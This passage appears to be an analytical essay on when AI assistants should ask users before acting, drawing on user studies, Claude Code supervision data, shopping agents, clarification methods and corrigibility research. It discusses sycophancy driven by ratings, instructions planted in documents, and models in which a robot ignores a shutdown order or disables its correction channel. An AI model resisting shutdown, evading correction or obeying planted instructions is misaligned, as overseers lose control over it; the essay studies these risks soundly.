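| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Few participants thought the questions took much effort, and participants later asked for fewer changes based on taste. For a company that profits from satisfying users, k could therefore be negative, at least when the assistant asks two relevant questions with ready-made options. Such a company would want its assistant to ask even if it didn't care about mistakes.

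The drop in checking is less welcome. People who had answered questions accepted 60 percent of the answers that broke a requirement on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 percent when the broken requirement was on another topic. In the smart-lock task, for example, the assistant might respect a user's wish to install the lock herself but choose one that would arrive a week after her deadline. She was less likely to notice this after being asked about installation. A question can therefore improve the assistant's information about the user but also lower q, the chance that she notices what is still wrong. A company could in principle have its assistant ask a couple of questions and then express as much confidence as the company liked about everything else.

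I would not put much weight on the sizes of these effects. Participants weren't spending their own money, and the difference in how often they named the planted fault (38 percent without questions, 30 percent with them) could be due to chance. The experiment also can't separate the effect of being asked from that of getting an answer that fits better. The assistant asked its questions before it had a plan, so we learn little about the other kind of asking, where the assistant shows the user what it is about to do and waits.

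### Do users notice mistakes?

Users do punish errors they can see. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant always argued for a wrong answer in the final round. Among participants who talked with the assistant and got feedback, it persuaded them 67 percent of the time if its earlier advice had been helpful and 21 percent if it hadn't. An assistant with a bad record therefore loses much of its influence, but a good record makes users more likely to accept a later mistake. This weakens the case for relying on repeat business to keep assistants honest.

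*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of failures by AI agents and found that 237 of them, or 3.6 percent, were about an agent that expressed too much certainty. One user said, in effect, that a confident wrong answer is worse than no answer. But people can report only the overconfidence they notice, and a mistake about taste is harder to notice than a mistake about facts, because Alice may never learn about the quieter hotel that Rob ruled out.

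User ratings are a poor guide to an assistant's accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*) gave one model four sets of instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy or improve an email with the resulting assistants. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to judge claims on their merits was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the default version, which had no special instructions. Participants nonetheless found the more accurate version less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy than the default.

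People disliked the version that stood its ground, so a company that trains on such ratings will get an assistant that gives way too readily when a user pushes back, rather than one that resists correction. The result is therefore not further evidence that companies gain from overconfident assistants. Making the assistant more flattering than the default also didn't raise its ratings further. The pressure from ratings may therefore produce an assistant that rarely asks what the user wants and then agrees with whatever she says.

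### What one company's data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. New users interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent, although experienced users were also twice as likely to let it run without approving each step. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), while 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague request. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. It therefore deliberately accepts some delay from questions, in a product whose users are mostly programmers and would soon notice code that did the wrong thing.

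Six months later the same company stopped asking users for permission by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check, rather than the user, would review the agent's actions, and an October update extended this to most Claude apps. Users had been approving 97 percent of permission requests. In a test with 1,053 paid programmers, people stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89 percent.

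These figures are a legitimate reason for an assistant to ask less. When the user is fallible, Δ is the harm she prevents minus the benefit she loses by rejecting good options. If Alice caught 13.6 percent of bad hotels, the rate at which those testers caught bad commands, and also turned down 3 percent of good ones, Δ under Rob's original prior would fall from 8 to about 0.5. An assistant with perfectly calibrated beliefs would then skip any question that was noticeably burdensome.

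The company also had a commercial reason. At business customers that adopted the new mode, users submitted about 25 percent more code changes, though those customers may already have differed from others. That gain appears immediately, while any loss from fewer approvals would appear later. Outsiders can only guess which reason mattered more. Neither reason would require the company to make Claude more certain about what users want.

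The automated check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, but it isn't designed to detect whether the user would like the result. Users reject 39 percent of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, so asking about plans evidently provides useful information. An assistant that stopped asking about them because users readily approve routine commands would lose that information.

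### Agents that buy things

The commercial incentive to understate uncertainty affects users' money most directly in shopping agents. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents that look for products, and increasingly pay for them, on the user's behalf. Users pay OpenAI a subscription for Dots, while Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026). By the earlier calculation, Meta should have a stronger incentive than OpenAI to let its agent complete purchases without asking.

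Muse and Dots both currently ask the user to authorise each purchase. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Meta says that Muse needs separate approval every time, even if the shopper has connected the shop and saved a payment method. Dots pay through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) adds that every purchase involves a security check and that buyers keep their card's usual protection in eligible disputes. The wallet opened in November to US subscribers on Pro, which costs more than the $20 plan, and Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that it was extended to Plus subscribers in December.

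The conditions against understatement are all present at the checkout. A charge on a card statement is easy to notice and trace, and a disputed payment costs somebody money. Sataua (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend for them. OpenAI's earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, was prone to errors, and few merchants adopted it, because OpenAI charged them a fee. The company retired it in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The approvals are on record, but it is an inference that these considerations influenced either company.

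Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) quotes an interview in which Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's work on payments, said of shoppers who have found something exciting that "we want to be able to get them through to that endpoint". Any shop would say the same about finishing a sale, so the remark isn't evidence that OpenAI wants its agent to overrate how well it knows the buyer. None of the companies' conduct described here involves deliberately making an assistant more certain of its beliefs about its users.

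Approval at the checkout is also a late and rather narrow form of deferring, because by then the agent has decided which shops to search, what to leave out and which product to show the user. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a price cut on a television its user has already bought, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once she approves. That carries very little risk, because nearly everyone would want the $300 back. Choosing a hotel carries more. If Rob is too sure that Alice cares mainly about price, it will show her a cheap room on a busy road, she may well approve it, and Meta or a similar company will collect the commission. She has no reason to ask for a refund, because she never saw the quiet room she would have liked better.

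## What keeps an assistant asking and correctable when its prior may be wrong?

Dots and Muse ask for approval before every purchase, however sure they are of what the buyer wants. A fixed rule like this works even if the agent's beliefs are wrong, but it doesn't show which decisions would benefit most from a question. To identify those, an assistant needs good beliefs about the user and a way of acting on them. Recent methods that weigh the benefit of a question against the burden of answering it get better results with far fewer questions, but most rely on the assistant's own estimate of its uncertainty. An overconfident assistant therefore also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on that estimate.

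### Weighing a question against acting

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* introduces REVOIR, a procedure that a language model can follow without extra training. Given an ambiguous request, it works as follows:

1. The model lists several things the user might mean and scores each for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to add up to 1, serve as its belief about the user.
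2. It drafts some questions. For each one, it simulates the answer under each possible intention, updates its belief, and estimates how well it could then do the task. The value of asking is the average of these estimates, minus a penalty for the user's effort.
3. It estimates how well it would do by acting now. If the user can correct the result, it adds the expected value of a second attempt, minus the effort of correcting.
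4. It asks if asking has the higher value, and otherwise acts.

The ADAPT benchmark tests such methods on cooking tasks in a simulated home. Each simulated user has hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The table shows the results for new users.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 29% | 0 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 43% | 9.5 |
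| Always asks | 51% | 22 |
| REVOIR | 50% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, shown examples of other users | 56% | 2.0 |
| Model that knows the preferences | 66% | 0 |

For users whose profiles were among the examples, REVOIR satisfied 59 percent of preferences and the fine-tuned model 44 percent. REVOIR needed about a fifth as many questions in both cases.

Much of this gain came from better beliefs about the user's preferences. The version in the table kept a separate probability for each preference. Another version used the same decision rule but assigned probabilities to complete sets of preferences, which may be harder to calibrate. Without examples, it satisfied only 33 to 36 percent of preferences, no better than an ordinary agent that reasons before each step.

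REVOIR also asks less when users can correct it. The experiment used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. In one setting, REVOIR asked 5.2 questions on average when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. An agent that asked until its uncertainty fell below a tuned threshold asked more questions when the user could correct it, 9.9 instead of 3.9.

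Ordinary reasoning agents generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort rose. They seem to have spent the extra reasoning on writing a better answer instead of considering whether they had understood the request. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did very well without asking because it listed the actors from every version of the film. That works for a factual question, but not when Rob has to choose one hotel to book for Alice.

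REVOIR's decisions are only as good as its beliefs, which come from a language model's scores. Suppose Alice wants either a quiet hotel or a central one. The right one is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0, and answering a question lowers that value by 1. If Rob correctly thinks it 70 percent likely that she wants quiet, it expects a value of 9 from asking and 7 from booking the quiet hotel, so it asks. If it overconfidently puts the probability at 95 percent, it expects 9.5 from booking, so it books without asking, and Alice gets 2 less on average than if it had asked.

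Corrections reduce this loss but don't remove the error. In the question-answering tests, REVOIR set the chance of a correction at one minus the probability of its most probable hypothesis. An overconfident assistant using this shortcut therefore underestimates both the value of asking a question and the chance that the user will correct it.

REVOIR still performed well when users behaved differently from its model of them. In one test, simulated users dismissed a fifth of its requests with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR did as well as or better than nearly all the alternatives. But all its main results come from simulated users, and the researchers didn't test what happens when its beliefs about users are too narrow.

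### Other ways of choosing questions

A common alternative is to ask the question that should reduce uncertainty most. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores questions this way, and its agent can ask when a call to an outside tool fails because information is missing. A failed call reveals a gap even to an overconfident agent. But a booking system will accept the wrong hotel without returning an error, so relying on failed calls wouldn't catch most mistakes about taste.

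Reducing uncertainty isn't always useful either. Rob may not know which newspaper Alice reads, but her answer wouldn't change which hotel it should book. A version of REVOIR that used uncertainty reduction in place of the value of information needed more questions to give answers of similar quality.

The value-of-information method from Dong and colleagues, introduced in the first section, also takes the stakes into account. In one test, a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess at an animal. An agent with a confidence threshold stops asking at the same level of confidence in both tasks, while an agent using this method keeps asking for longer when a mistake matters more. But the method relies on probabilities that the model states when prompted, and these may be as overconfident as the ranges a small model stated for the Swiss travellers.

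Training can teach a model to ask without giving it an explicit prior. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* starts with detailed descriptions of photographs and removes up to 15 details from each. It then rewards a small model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With one question per missing detail, the model recovered 28 percent of the details before training and 78 percent afterwards. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14 percent before and after, so training improved its questions rather than its guesses. In a study with 76 people, the trained model helped users match a picture more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

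When the trained model could choose how much to ask, it still stopped too early, which lowered recovery by 7 to 13 percentage points. This may be because it never had to decide when to stop during training, where it asked one question per missing detail unless the simulated user ran out of patience. Training with impatient users didn't make the model better at serving them.

This approach does not rely on a model's stated confidence, but it moves the problem into the training data. If the simulated users are more alike than real ones, the model will learn that some questions are rarely worth asking, much as it would from a narrow prior.

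### Widening the prior

A developer who suspects that a model's probability distribution over user preferences is too narrow can widen it before calculating the value of asking the user a question. Choosing how much to widen it is difficult, because an assistant with too much uncertainty underuses the information it has and proposes worse plans.

A *minimum-spread rule* is more selective, because it widens only beliefs that are narrower than a set floor. For a new user, the obvious floor is the measured between-person spread, which would keep a company from mistakenly using the standard error instead. The floor has to be lower for an established user, or the assistant could never learn from her.

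The rate at which a user's tastes change suggests where to set a floor on the assistant's uncertainty. In the survey example, each report has noise with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose a user's tastes drift by a standard deviation of 1 per year and she gives one report a month. The assistant's uncertainty about her tastes then settles at a standard deviation of about 0.73, however many years she uses it. For a plan with an estimated value of 1, that gives a Δ of about 0.03, so the assistant should still ask if a question lowers the payoff by only 0.01.

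The drawback of a floor on the standard deviation is that the assistant keeps asking about things it already knows. Suppose it estimates a plan's value at 1 with a standard deviation of 1/3, and a floor of 0.6 makes it ask a question that lowers the payoff by 0.01 before counting any benefit from the answer. If 1/3 was correct, the question wastes almost the full 0.01. If the standard deviation should have been 1, the question adds a net 0.073. The floor is therefore worth having if more than about 12 percent of such confident estimates have a standard deviation three times too small.

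### Checking the prior against the user's choices

Developers can also look for evidence that a prior is wrong. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) explains that a *prior-data conflict* occurs when the data point to values the prior treats as very unlikely. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) describes a standard check that calculates how probable such surprising data would be if the prior were right.

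In the survey example, a user gave three reports averaging −2, and the population mean was 1. With the mistaken spread of 0.02, an average at least this far from the population mean should occur less than 1 percent of the time, so the check signals a conflict. With the correct spread of 2, it should occur 19 percent of the time, so the check finds no conflict.

The check detects a bad prior much more reliably across many users than from one. Three noisy reports from a single person often look compatible with the narrow prior even when it is badly wrong. But a developer who set the check to flag 1 percent of new users if the prior were right would see it flag about 20 percent.

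When the prior conflicts with the data, the assistant needs a different prior. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) mentions preparing a series of progressively weaker priors in advance and moving along it until the conflict disappears. This stops the analyst from inventing a new prior to suit the data, but it may not widen the prior enough. If the next spread in the series were 0.5, the conflict would disappear at the 1 percent level, but the estimate for this user would be 0.53 when it should be −1.25.

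Even this partial repair helps. The assistant would have acted without asking under the spread of 0.02, but under the spread of 0.5 its Δ after the three reports is about 0.03. Unless the question was fairly burdensome, it would therefore ask this user, and she could refuse.

A very wide prior would avoid conflicts, because almost nothing would surprise the assistant. *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) warns that such a prior can still bias the analysis, so passing the check doesn't show that a prior is good.

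A conflict between a new request and the assistant's prior can also have several causes. If Alice has always wanted detailed answers and the assistant now receives a request for short ones, she may have changed her mind, be in a hurry or be sarcastic. The request may also come from instructions that somebody hid in a document. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, trained an agent to choose between keeping its belief, adding a new one, limiting a belief to one context, revising it, holding the new claim until there is more evidence, and asking the user. They tuned the agent to ask at most once in 12 interactions.

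In tests on simulated histories, the agent accepted 83.5 percent of real changes in preference and 11.5 percent of planted ones. A simpler method that favoured recent statements accepted 85.7 percent of the real changes but also 51.6 percent of the planted ones. Making an assistant easier for its user to correct can therefore also make it easier for others to manipulate.

### Why an assistant can't ask about everything

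Given these difficulties, a designer might prefer an assistant that asks every time. The off-switch game seems to support that choice, but it assumes a single round, a user who never errs and questions that take no effort. Two alignment researchers relaxed these assumptions one at a time and found that each change could stop the assistant from deferring.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions, one worth −1 to the user and the other worth +1. The robot proposes the bad one, and the user tells it to shut down. It correctly concludes that this action is bad, but it still has 99 rounds in which it might find a good one. To maximise her expected utility, it should ignore her order, do nothing this round and propose the other action in the next. The conflict disappears if she can also answer "wait", because an order to shut down then indicates that she sees nothing worth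 doing, and the robot has no reason to stay on.

Over many rounds, the robot can ask fewer questions by having the user approve a whole plan at once. But a long plan with many branches is hard to judge, and the more mistakes she makes, the more reason the robot has to disregard her answers. The designer can make her answers reliable again by having the robot ask about each small step instead.

That solution fails once answering questions takes effort. Imagine a household robot that asks before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a sofa cushion. If tidying up takes 200 such actions and each question takes five seconds to answer, its owner spends about 17 minutes supervising a job that she might have done faster herself. The robot would be very easy to correct but practically useless. A robot that weighs the burden of its questions will therefore sometimes act without asking, even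 if it would stop as soon as she told it to.

In most of these examples, a robot that failed to defer waited or did something cautious instead of carrying out the plan the user had rejected. The researchers therefore suggest treating correctability as a matter of degree. One of them argues that an assistant should ask only when it is really uncertain, which is sensible but works only if its uncertainty is well calibrated.

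### Acting first and undoing later

An assistant can ask less without much risk if the user can easily undo what it does. Under Rob's original hotel prior, there is a 40 percent chance that Alice doesn't want the hotel, in which case keeping it would lower her utility by 20 on average. Suppose that a question lowers her utility by 1, and that cancelling an unwanted booking carries no fee but annoys her enough to lower it by 2. If Rob books first, she loses about 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average, slightly less than if Rob asks. If the booking is non-refundable, she loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average when Rob books first.

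Rob must also consider whether she will notice an unwanted booking in time to cancel it. If she misses the deadline for one unwanted booking in ten, the expected loss from booking first rises from 0.8 to about 1.5, and asking is better again.

An overconfident assistant sees little difference between refundable and non-refundable bookings. If Rob's prior about Alice's preferences runs only from −2 to +22, it expects a non-refundable booking to lose her less than 0.1, so it books without asking. A designer can prevent this by requiring Rob to ask before doing anything irreversible, whatever it believes about Alice. Rob has to recognise what is irreversible, but it can usually learn that from the hotel's cancellation terms, without knowing anything about her tastes.

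### Safeguards that don't depend on the prior

The simplest safeguard of this kind is a stop command that always works, like the hard-coded shutdown in Carey's games. But somebody has to notice the problem in time, and the system must be unable to bypass the command. Stopping also doesn't change what the assistant believes, so if Rob stops a booking but still thinks the hotel suits Alice, it may book the same hotel again next month.

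*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) makes deference part of the assistant's objective. The assistant has five goals, in order of priority: waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task well. Its overall score is a weighted sum of its scores on the five, with weights set so that no success at the task can make up for failing to wait.

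Let d, t, i and u be the weights on deference, truthfulness, low impact and usefulness, and let M be the most that the task can be worth to the human, for better or worse. The score for deference is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone. The main condition is

2d > 2t + i + 2Mu.

The left side is what the assistant loses on deference by acting alone. The right side is the most it could gain on truthfulness, low impact and the task combined. The condition doesn't include the assistant's estimate of how likely the human is to approve, so an assistant that is certain of her approval still waits.

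Nayebi proves that such an assistant waits whenever it can, even if the human makes mistakes. If the assistant has learned its goals slightly wrong or plans imperfectly, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible grows at most in proportion to these errors. The proof also covers many rounds and copies that the assistant creates. But if attackers can rewrite the assistant's goals, no general procedure can determine whether the modified assistant will ever misbehave, although auditors can still check it over a limited number of steps.

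These guarantees cover only deference. Nayebi shows that an assistant can satisfy the corrigibility conditions and still do harm on average. To rule this out, the human must refuse any action that her information suggests is worse than shutting down, and shutting down must be harmless on average. The programmers in Anthropic's test missed most of the dangerous commands, so they fell far short of the first requirement.

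Always asking can also waste what the assistant knows. In the earlier operating-system example, it gave a lower average payoff than asking selectively (1 against 1.75). If the assistant also told the user which version the code was for, always asking would give 2. Nayebi's truthfulness goal forbids false statements but doesn't require the assistant to volunteer useful information. The framework has no penalty for asking, so a household robot built this way would ask about the mug.

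*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a method that preserves more of the assistant's usefulness. It starts from any goal and changes the rewards so that the assistant has no reason to resist correction. Suppose a task is worth 10 under the original goal, and a correction has an even chance of arriving and reducing this to 0. The assistant can disable the correction channel, but doing so subtracts 1 from its reward.

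| What the assistant does | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task and rejects corrections | 10 | 10 |
| Does the task and accepts corrections | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disables the channel, set to reject corrections | 9 | 9 |
| Disables the channel, set to accept corrections | 9 | 9.1 |

The designer first lets the assistant reject corrections without penalty, so it has no reason to use resources to disable the correction channel. The designer then rewards each action as if the assistant had rejected any correction, whether or not it does, and adds a small bonus (here 0.1) for accepting. The assistant now gets the most reward by doing the task normally and accepting corrections.

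The paper proves that an assistant with the transformed goal performs the same as one with the original goal until someone sends a correction. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't reward avoiding corrections for its own sake, and that the world responds to the assistant's actions in the same way whatever its goal is. Disabling the correction channel also has to have some downside for the assistant, because the new rewards don't discourage it otherwise. An assistant with an overconfident prior would still accept corrections, because errors in its predictions affect the values of accepting and rejecting them equally.

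In a small simulated world, an agent trained this way usually accepted legitimate shutdown signals and disabled illegitimate ones. Agents with other reward schemes almost never did both. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for large language models.

The transformation gives the assistant no new reason to ask. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth between 0 and 20 to Alice, it will book a non-refundable room and then accept her correction, which comes too late. The paper acknowledges that permanent damage may happen before people correct the assistant, and that they may not know what correction to make.

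### What if the user is wrong?

An assistant that always obeys will carry out even a user's mistakes, such as an accidental request to cancel a non-refundable flight. This is why the best robot in Milli and colleagues' model sometimes overrules its user.

But the orders an assistant is most inclined to overrule are disproportionately those its prior gets wrong. In the earlier example, two assistants were equally sure a plan was harmless. With 1 percent of orders mistaken, a stop order was right 12 percent of the time for the assistant whose confidence came from good evidence and 98 percent of the time for the one whose confidence came from a narrow prior.

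Suppose that one in twenty confident assistants is overconfident and the rest are well-informed. About 31 percent of new users order an overconfident assistant to stop, compared with about 1 percent for a well-informed one, so overconfident assistants receive 59 percent of all stop orders. Overall, 63 percent of stop orders prevent harm. The figure exceeds half once about 3 percent of confident assistants are overconfident. A developer who can't be sure of keeping the overconfident share below that level should have the assistant obey stop orders, even though most of its confident beliefs are correct.

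This calculation assumes that stopping is harmless and that users' mistakes are independent. When stopping would do damage, as with the cancelled flight, the assistant can explain the consequence and ask for confirmation before it obeys. If 1 percent of orders are slips, and users mistakenly confirm a slip 1 percent of the time, only about 1 in 10,000 orders would be a confirmed slip. Confirmation won't help with a user who is persistently wrong about the same thing. The assistant can tell her why it disagrees, but if it then obeys her, it will keep serving her badly.
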